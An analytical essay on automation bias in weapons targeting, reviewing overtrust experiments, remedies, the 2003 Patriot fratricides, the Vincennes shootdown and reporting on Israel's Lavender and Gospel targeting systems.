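People deferred to the machine far more often in an experiment where they could not look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a simulated drone mission and reminded them that a mistake could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot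 gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random, so it agreed with participants half the time whether or not they were right. When it introduced itself, it told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The first experiment had 135 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

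| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The online participants did worse than chance when the robot disagreed with them. This can happen because a robot that contradicts people at random will mostly contradict correct answers if people are usually right. Someone whose first answers are right 65% of the time, and who always gives way when such a robot disagrees, will be right in only 35% of those cases.

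A humanlike body did not explain the result. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, participants still changed 65.1% of their identifications when the adviser was a plain machine whose advice appeared in a text box. That interface is closer to a turret's display than a talking humanoid is.

The participants showed some caution. They were less likely to change an identification if they had first said "civilian", and those who resisted the robot had been more confident to begin with. They had no feedback on anyone's accuracy, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an observer believed to be better can be reasonable. They could in principle have noticed that the robot was guessing, because an adviser that agrees only half the time with someone who does better than chance is probably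 no better than chance. But few people would work this out in 12 trials without knowing their own score.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers or police. The participants were more like gunners who have glimpsed something and must rely on memory than gunners who can keep looking through the sights.

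### Why people accept bad proposals

These experiments do not isolate the effect of time pressure well. Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds. But these rounds varied both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came after the easier ones, so the increase could come from haste (the obvious explanation), a worse picture or tiredness.

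The automated aid did not free Skitka's students to attend to other things. Those with the aid found the work just as hard as those without it, and they were no better at keeping the target centred. Perhaps they stopped watching the gauges but had to watch the aid instead. Scharre expected ATLAS to give the crew more time to decide, and a better design might free more attention, but an army should measure this before it cuts a crew from three people to one.

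Supervising more systems adds to the problem, because a drone that needs a decision must wait until the operator notices it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* calculates how much these delays reduce the number of drones one person can control. Allowing for every kind of delay lowered the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even under management by exception, the estimate fell by 36%. A simple model's estimate of ten drones per person would therefore fall to three in the worst case and six under management by exception. The calculation doesn't measure the quality of approvals, but an operator who has lost track of a drone is less able to judge its next target.

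An aid's good record can also make people worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In a simulation of industrial process control, people first completed several trials with an aid that made no errors. Their accuracy then fell much more when the aid unexpectedly gave a wrong answer than when it suddenly became unavailable.

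Better software can reduce the number of wrong shots while making the approval more of a formality. Suppose the software nominates 400 targets and 80 are wrong. An alert reviewer catches three quarters of the errors, so 20 get through. An improved version makes only 20 wrong nominations, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches a quarter of them, so 15 get through. The improved version is safer, but most of the safety now comes from the software. If the software then makes 80 errors again on new terrain, a reviewer who stays relaxed will let 60 through.

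BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a test in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the mistakes they still made. Expertise protects only partly against this bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms at every level of experience.

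The display may matter as much as the person's attitude to machines. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would turn off. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and the danger of a wrong decision did not affect their choices.

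Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, not because they looked and preferred the computer. If she is right, a turret's screen should put independent evidence beside the software's label, where the gunner will have to see it. The written scenario made the gauges easy to check, since students had both readings in front of them and no aircraft to fly. Some students consistently leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges, so their preferences cancelled out in the average.

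The difference between the cadets and Holbrook's participants is consistent with this explanation, since the cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. But the groups and tasks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Changing views can also interrupt a person's understanding of the scene. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for switching between drone cameras that zoomed out to a synthetic view of the area and then zoomed in again, instead of cutting abruptly. It took several seconds longer but helped people decide where to point the second camera. The results also supported letting the operator control the wide view. This might have helped the soldiers who lost their place when ATLAS moved their view to a suspected target.

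Ruff and Calhoun also found that people worked faster when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. They suspected that people lost track of what the software was doing for them. A turret operator who is sometimes asked to approve one target and sometimes five at once could become confused in the same way, with more serious consequences.

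### Which remedies work

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students in the same flight simulator, varying their training, their displays and whether they worked alone or in pairs. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel more responsible for their decisions, and BrainFacts summarises a similar test with people choosing job candidates.

| Remedy | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
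| Training people that they must check every instruction | Skitka | No effect |
| Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction | Skitka | No effect |
| Adding a second crew member | Skitka | No effect |
| Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it | Skitka | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6; missed events did not fall |
| Making pilots accountable | Mosier and colleagues | No significant effect |
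| Stressing the user's responsibility for a hiring decision | BrainFacts | No effect |
| Rating job candidates on several factors instead of giving one score | BrainFacts | Helped |

Some obvious remedies therefore had no measurable effect. The first row resembles a line in a manual that orders gunners to verify every target, and the second resembles an on-screen reminder. Even after the successful training, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training also did not reduce omission errors, so it would not help a crew find a tank that the software had missed.

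The most surprising result is that adding a second crew member did not help, since two people should notice more than one. Each may have relied on the other. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties, and both students watched the same screen. A second person with a separate sensor might help more, but Skitka did not test that.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from looking back through the data, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. An army also cannot easily make gunners feel accountable, even if it announces that they are responsible for every shot.

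When explaining their decisions, the same pilots were also likely to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. Such false memories could make an attack harder to investigate, because a gunner may sincerely say that he saw a weapon on the truck when he saw only the label. A recording of what was on the screen and how long he looked at it would be better evidence.

Requiring a written reason for each approval would be a stronger form of accountability, but none of these experiments tested it on people approving targets. The requirement would force a pause, though people might soon enter the same phrase every time, and a crew under attack could not write anything.

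Another possibility is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts of this general kind reduced overtrust. But their own participants chose an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Deciding first may work better if people can look at the evidence again before they give their final answer.

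Displaying the software's uncertainty or describing its testing has a similar limitation, because both depend on accurate information. People in Skitka's written scenarios used reliability figures sensibly, and the cadets responded to a description of how much testing the adviser had undergone, but the Air Force program's 90% confidence was badly wrong.

An army could also plant false targets among the real nominations, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert. Commanders could then measure how often each gunner accepts an invalid target. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that regular errors might also keep gunners vigilant. The experiments described here do not show whether this would happen, because they used deliberate errors to measure people's performance, not to improve it. In a real turret, the software would have to make it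 impossible to fire at a planted target. Gunners might also grow careless if they assumed that any odd-looking target was a test.

### When people trust the machine too little

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They call this *algorithm aversion* and report that it was far more common than following wrong advice. A turret gunner who rejects valid targets may get the crew killed.

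But the figure probably exaggerates the problem. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. The 702 civilians each identified five aircraft in the easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total. They report 1,592. They therefore seem to have included people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, and so were not rejecting anything.

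The same problem affects the rate of automation bias, in the opposite direction. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people who were right at first. If the 8.3% and 18.2% are shares of a total that includes people who were already wrong, both groups gave way to the AI when it contradicted them more often than these figures suggest. The cadets would still compare well, because they were probably right more often at first and so had more opportunities to be misled.

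There is better evidence that people distrust machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others accepted that the robot might have useful information but did not trust its moral reasoning, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. People can evidently defer to software about what an object is while distrusting it about what to do about it. A gunner's approval involves both questions, and a mistaken label can settle the second without the software giving moral advice. Few people object to shooting at an enemy tank in battle, so a gunner who accepts that the object is a tank may see nothing left to decide.

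In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors when they later worked without it, and they extended the bias to ambiguous images. Crews who have learned from the turret what a target looks like may likewise repeat some of its mistakes, even if they keep searching with their own eyes as Reago hoped.

### Approving one target and approving a group

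None of these experiments compared approving targets one at a time with approving several at once, so they do not directly test Russell's claim about group approval. Skitka's students received a separate instruction for each event and still followed most of the wrong ones, which shows that separate approvals do not guarantee careful judgement.

A list might make matters worse, because a gunner who can approve all five targets with one button has no natural reason to pause over the fourth, and rejecting it may take more steps than accepting them all. But a list might also help, because a gunner may notice a lorry more easily beside four tanks than alone. The effect could depend on details such as the size of the pictures and whether the gunner can remove one target without cancelling the rest.

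Researchers could test the effect of grouping targets without much difficulty. They could show trained gunners the same nominations, including some known to be wrong, and ask half to approve each one separately and half to approve lists of five. Both groups would need the same total time; otherwise, haste could explain a difference between them. The researchers would record how often each group approved valid and invalid targets, and could repeat the test with less time, more targets or better software. The soldiers who gave the Army their opinions of the ATLAS interface in 2020 would have been good participants.

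## Accident investigations of supervised air defence weapons

Air defence crews have worked for decades with weapons that classify targets and can fire by themselves. Some of their mistakes have killed friendly pilots and airline passengers. Official investigators then reconstructed what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and how long they had to decide. These investigations provide evidence about trained crews using real weapons, rather than students using simulators.

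### How Patriot and Aegis divide the work

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its radar finds an object, and its software classifies the object from its flight path and other signs. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the next step depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which puts a person "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the person "on the loop". The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

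John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in every step. Hawley thinks the Army left the war far too confident in automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence an attack once it had begun.

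Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and weapons. It can automate everything from tracking to firing, but the captain can keep the decision to fire, as the captain of USS Vincennes did in 1988. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at short range, leaves even less for people to do. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that once a crew switches Phalanx to automatic, it can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without immediate supervision.

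### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado early on 23 March. As the Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide.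 They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

The simplest check would have been to wait. The inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They couldn't easily ask anyone, either. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was working apart from its headquarters, which has nothing to do with automatic firing.)

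The IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply was not independent evidence that the classification was correct. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators thought this made the accident more likely, although a Tornado whose IFF had lost power might not have answered that query either.

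The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of concentrating on those Iraq was known to have. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

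Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died.

Commanders wanted to check targets again before Patriot fired, so they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Several Patriot radars close together had been following the same aircraft, and interference between them had produced a "ghost track". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

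As the missile approached the target's expected position, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly. He had been returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported.

The officer did not realise he was giving approval, so it was less than a formality. The standby arrangement had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The shooting was also a failure of what Sari calls individuation, because the missile hit an aircraft that nobody had selected. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this recommendation hindsight, and does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

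### Crews trained to trust the software

In the public summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, when it engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

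There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, and the board estimated millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could lead a unit to fire on one.

In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) summarises the answer. Designers had automated every function they could and left people to monitor the result, a job that people do badly. Crews then relied on the software without questioning it, as their training and commanders had taught them to. Laboratory experiments find the same automation bias. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for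 emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and accused Patriot's developers and users of "blind faith in technology".

Hawley concludes that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated weapon "a de facto fully automated system". Russell said something similar about ATLAS, but Hawley's claim is that the algorithm takes over the decision if the crew cannot challenge it. A better crew might keep some control. Hawley has a stake in this explanation, since he warned of such problems in a 1992 paper and the Army did not act on it. Still, his warning came 11 years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards.

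Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk substantially, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. He puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot. Soldiers tested the design only when it was nearly complete, too late for basic changes. Better software would surely have helped, but training might also have helped in both shootings. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited a little longer before firing, and in the other shooting the tactical director could have known which mode his batteries were in.

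### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

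The official investigation found that the crew had misread the aircraft's speed and bearing as well as its altitude, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was flying slowly in a civilian corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quoted Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" about the aircraft's intentions. When the Department of Defense approved its *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), it also withdrew an administrative censure.

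Ding suggests that the displays are part of the explanation. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pushed for an indicator of how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's display lacked one, so the crew had to work out the change during a battle by comparing altitude readings from different moments. Someone may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

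Another possibility is that Aegis changed the number it used to label the airliner to one that another American ship, USS Sides, had entered, and then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Aegis gave no alert about the change.

This accident is almost the reverse of the Patriot shootings. Rogers was looking for evidence, and the reports he received helped persuade him to fire, so his approval does not look like a formality. Rogers's crew would have done better to trust the machine's altitude data. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the launch. If that is right, a crew with similar information could judge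 the aircraft correctly.

The case supports Jette's point that people under stress make mistakes. It gives less support to letting the software fire, because a correct altitude is not enough to identify an airliner, and an automatic mode would have protected Flight 655 only if the crew had given it suitable rules beforehand.

### Whether human control has become nominal

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines several failures, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases. Bode and Watts argue that these accidents are part of a wider pattern, in which each upgrade handed another task to the machine until operators who had once controlled the weapon mostly supervised it. The operators' remaining job is minimal but extremely difficult, because they do very little until they must understand the whole situation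 and step in.

In automatic mode, several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts doubt that a person can deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in that time. They argue that everyday use of air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries operate, has created an unspoken standard of acceptable human control while diplomats are still debating what the standard should be. They want the law to require operators to understand how the weapon selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. The operators who fired on the Tornado arguably fell short of all three requirements.

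Defenders of these weapons can reply that they are used in narrow settings, mostly against missiles with nobody inside. Bode and Watts accept that crews use them within controlled limits. The weapons also save lives. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas in 2003, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Failing to intercept a missile can also be disastrous. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. Even Hawley favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to approve every shot.

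The six-second figure is good evidence that nobody can properly judge each target in automatic mode, but people still have some control because they decide when and where to switch that mode on. That may be enough for a ship in open water with only missiles coming at it. It wasn't enough for Patriot in 2003, because friendly aircraft were in the same airspace. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, but they acknowledge that their catalogue lists what weapons can do, while secret rules of engagement determine how crews use them.

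Accident investigators open an inquiry when something has gone wrong, so their reports can explain in detail how an approval failed but not how often approval works. American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in 2003, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. To judge how well the crews filtered targets, we would also need to know how often Patriot wrongly classified something as a missile and the crew held fire, but no such count appears to be public.

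The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose crews approved firing on every real missile and on two false ones out of some larger total. The last column uses the same ratio as the earlier examples, where 1 means approval is a formality.

| False missile reports in total (hypothetical) | Share that led to a shot | Ratio of valid to invalid approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 10 |
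| 200 | 1% | 100 |

The two shootings are consistent with every row of the table. Coalition pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to them, which may mean there were more than two false reports. But a radar can lock on to an aircraft without classifying it as a missile.

### Changes after 2003 and their effect

After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the specific shot. Patriot did not fire again during the war. Hawley points out that no more ballistic missiles arrived either, which was lucky because Air Force approval often comes too late to stop one. The absence of further accidents is therefore weak evidence that the new arrangement could have protected both the aircraft and the troops.

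The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, it requires the operator to consent explicitly to an engagement, without putting the launchers on standby. This removes the trap that caught the tactical director. The Army also gave trainees examples like the 2003 incidents and taught them to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen the training much. Hawley's laboratory demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, with good results. Units could then buy additional training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its courses and kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert.

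British reviewers recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning in the Tornado for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was already carrying out these recommendations in 2004. These changes reduce the number of false targets that reach a Patriot crew, so they help even when the crew's approval is a formality.

The public evidence on whether crews improved is thin and mostly discouraging. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, noted in 2005 that a proper evaluation of a Patriot battalion needed simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Its director later found that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews would face similar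 surprises in war. A similar accident happened with another system in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

### Turrets aimed at ground targets

A gunner on the ground can look at the target through the sights, a large advantage over the Patriot crews, who had to judge a symbol on a radar screen. Thales, which makes the Crotale air defence system, promotes its infrared camera on similar grounds, because radar shows that something is there but not what it is. A distant vehicle may also leave the gunner more time than an incoming missile would, though a tank that is already taking aim may not.

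Ground targeting is harder in other ways. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers an IFF query, and airliners follow known routes and broadcast a code, but a farmer's truck does none of these things. An air defence battery or a sentry gun can also stay in one place while its crew learn what normally passes by, whereas a tank keeps moving into places that may be new to its software. Ground vehicles, unlike missiles, nearly always have people inside.

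The F/A-18 shooting may apply most directly to automated turrets, because its cause did not depend on radar or speed. An officer gave an order that meant different things in different modes. The ATLAS prototype avoided this danger by requiring a soldier to operate the trigger. If the Army added Jette's approval by list, the same button press might release one shot in one mode and five in another, and the gunner would have to remember which mode the turret was in.

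## Reports of human approval of software-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Lavender and the Gospel are Israeli systems that help analysts find people and buildings for the air force to bomb. They don't aim or fire weapons, and hours may pass between a proposal and a strike, so an analyst could in principle take much longer to decide than a Patriot crew. Yet the most direct claims that human approval became a formality come from Israeli officers who used these systems in the war after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023.

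### From a name or a building to a strike

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns what known members have in common and checks everyone else for the same features. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

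Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies the probable technique as positive unlabeled learning. The software trains on some people whom analysts have labelled as militants and many unlabelled people, so its training data contains few confirmed civilians. The labels may also have been too broad. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark other civilians who use their phones in similar ways.

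The Gospel mostly identifies buildings and other physical objects. It searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other data for signs of targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers, and gives their coordinates. According to The Washington Post, an analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, which generated 100 a day. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes media claims that the analyst merely confirms a target before a commander accepts or rejects it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that the military said the Gospel had helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian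 casualties.

Abraham's witnesses describe roughly this route for a suspected low-ranking militant:

1. Lavender gives the person a score above the threshold.
2. An officer checks the name.
3. Somebody enters the name into tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which follows the person's phone and sends an alert when he seems to be at home.
4. A targeting officer marks the house, and others estimate how many civilians are inside and choose a bomb.
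5. The air force bombs the house.

Officers could put hundreds of names into the tracking software at once. One said he added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling. This resembles approval by list, since each entry is a particular person, but the software then looks for that person's phone. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The army then bombed that man at home with his family.

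### Twenty seconds for each name

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. According to Abraham's witnesses, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. For suspected junior militants, they only had to make sure the target was male, since the armed wings have no women, and they usually did this by listening to the target's voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

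This check can catch some errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who rejects every woman leaves 80 errors among 980 targets, so the share of errors falls from 10% to about 8%. But he is just as likely to approve a civilian man as a militant, so for men the approval is a formality.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks. Sixty checks take only 20 minutes, so an officer with dozens of names a day could have spent several minutes on each, unless other work filled the shift. B. said the officers had checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so once the system seemed to be right most of the time. People in the automation experiments also became less careful when an aid had a good record. Another officer defended the short check, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and that the army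 was willing to accept the errors.

The most important decision therefore probably came after the sample, when the army agreed in advance to accept almost anyone Lavender scored highly enough. That comes close to approval by description. The sample was large enough for a rough estimate (if it contained 400 names, the margin of error was about 3 percentage points), but it only measured accuracy at the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. Nobody has published an error rate for that longer list, but it was probably higher than the sample's 10%, which would mean more than 3,700 people were marked wrongly.

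Even the 90% accuracy figure depends on who counts as belonging to Hamas. One of the officers asked whether that should include someone who helps the group without being paid, or who left it years ago. Testers of vehicle recognition software had a clearer standard because they could agree on what a tank was.

### The Israeli military's reply and later investigations

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" used to cross-reference intelligence, and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the required procedure. An analyst must independently examine whatever the tools suggest, an authorised intelligence officer must approve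 the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm of that attack. A listing in Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. The IDF calls reports that the systems select targets autonomously "completely false".

That last denial does not fully address the account of Abraham's witnesses, who said a person approved each name but barely looked. The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that ranks people, with officers setting a threshold, but he stressed that humans make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

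The IDF's description of its review rules and the witnesses' accounts of what they did could both be accurate if officers broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. Two American newspapers published further investigations in December 2024. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. In the New York Times, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

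| Account | Check before officers accepted a person as a target |
|---|---|
| Abraham | For junior militants, whether the target was male |
| The Washington Post | One piece of human-derived intelligence instead of the previous two; sometimes only the target's sex, and sometimes nothing |
| Kingsley | In some units, hearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing; in others, a listing in Lavender |
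| IDF | Independent examination by an analyst, followed by an intelligence officer's approval |

The newspapers support Abraham's central claim that some officers relied almost entirely on Lavender, but they also show that this wasn't the practice everywhere. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. The widely cited 20 seconds is one officer's figure for one stage of the process, not an average for the whole army.

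The IDF told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. But superiors might have had trouble telling when an analyst had done so, and their approval adds little if they can't see what the analyst's check consisted of. According to the Post's sources, intelligence reports to senior commanders did not state whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew.

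Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the three investigations may not be fully independent. But B.'s testimony is more credible, at least about his own unit, because he was admitting to his own perfunctory checks and wasn't trying to discredit Lavender. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Jette's argument for the turret.

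RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The IDF has not published logs of how many names each analyst rejected or how long they spent on each one. Such logs would settle much of the dispute, but they would not show how many approved targets were valid. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed when it reviewed its strikes, so it may not know either.

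### How much harm better review could have prevented

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that any failures came from humans setting the wrong rules, not from machines malfunctioning. Reporting on Israel's rules for strikes supports much of his argument. On 7 October, the Israeli high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, Kingsley reported. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt.

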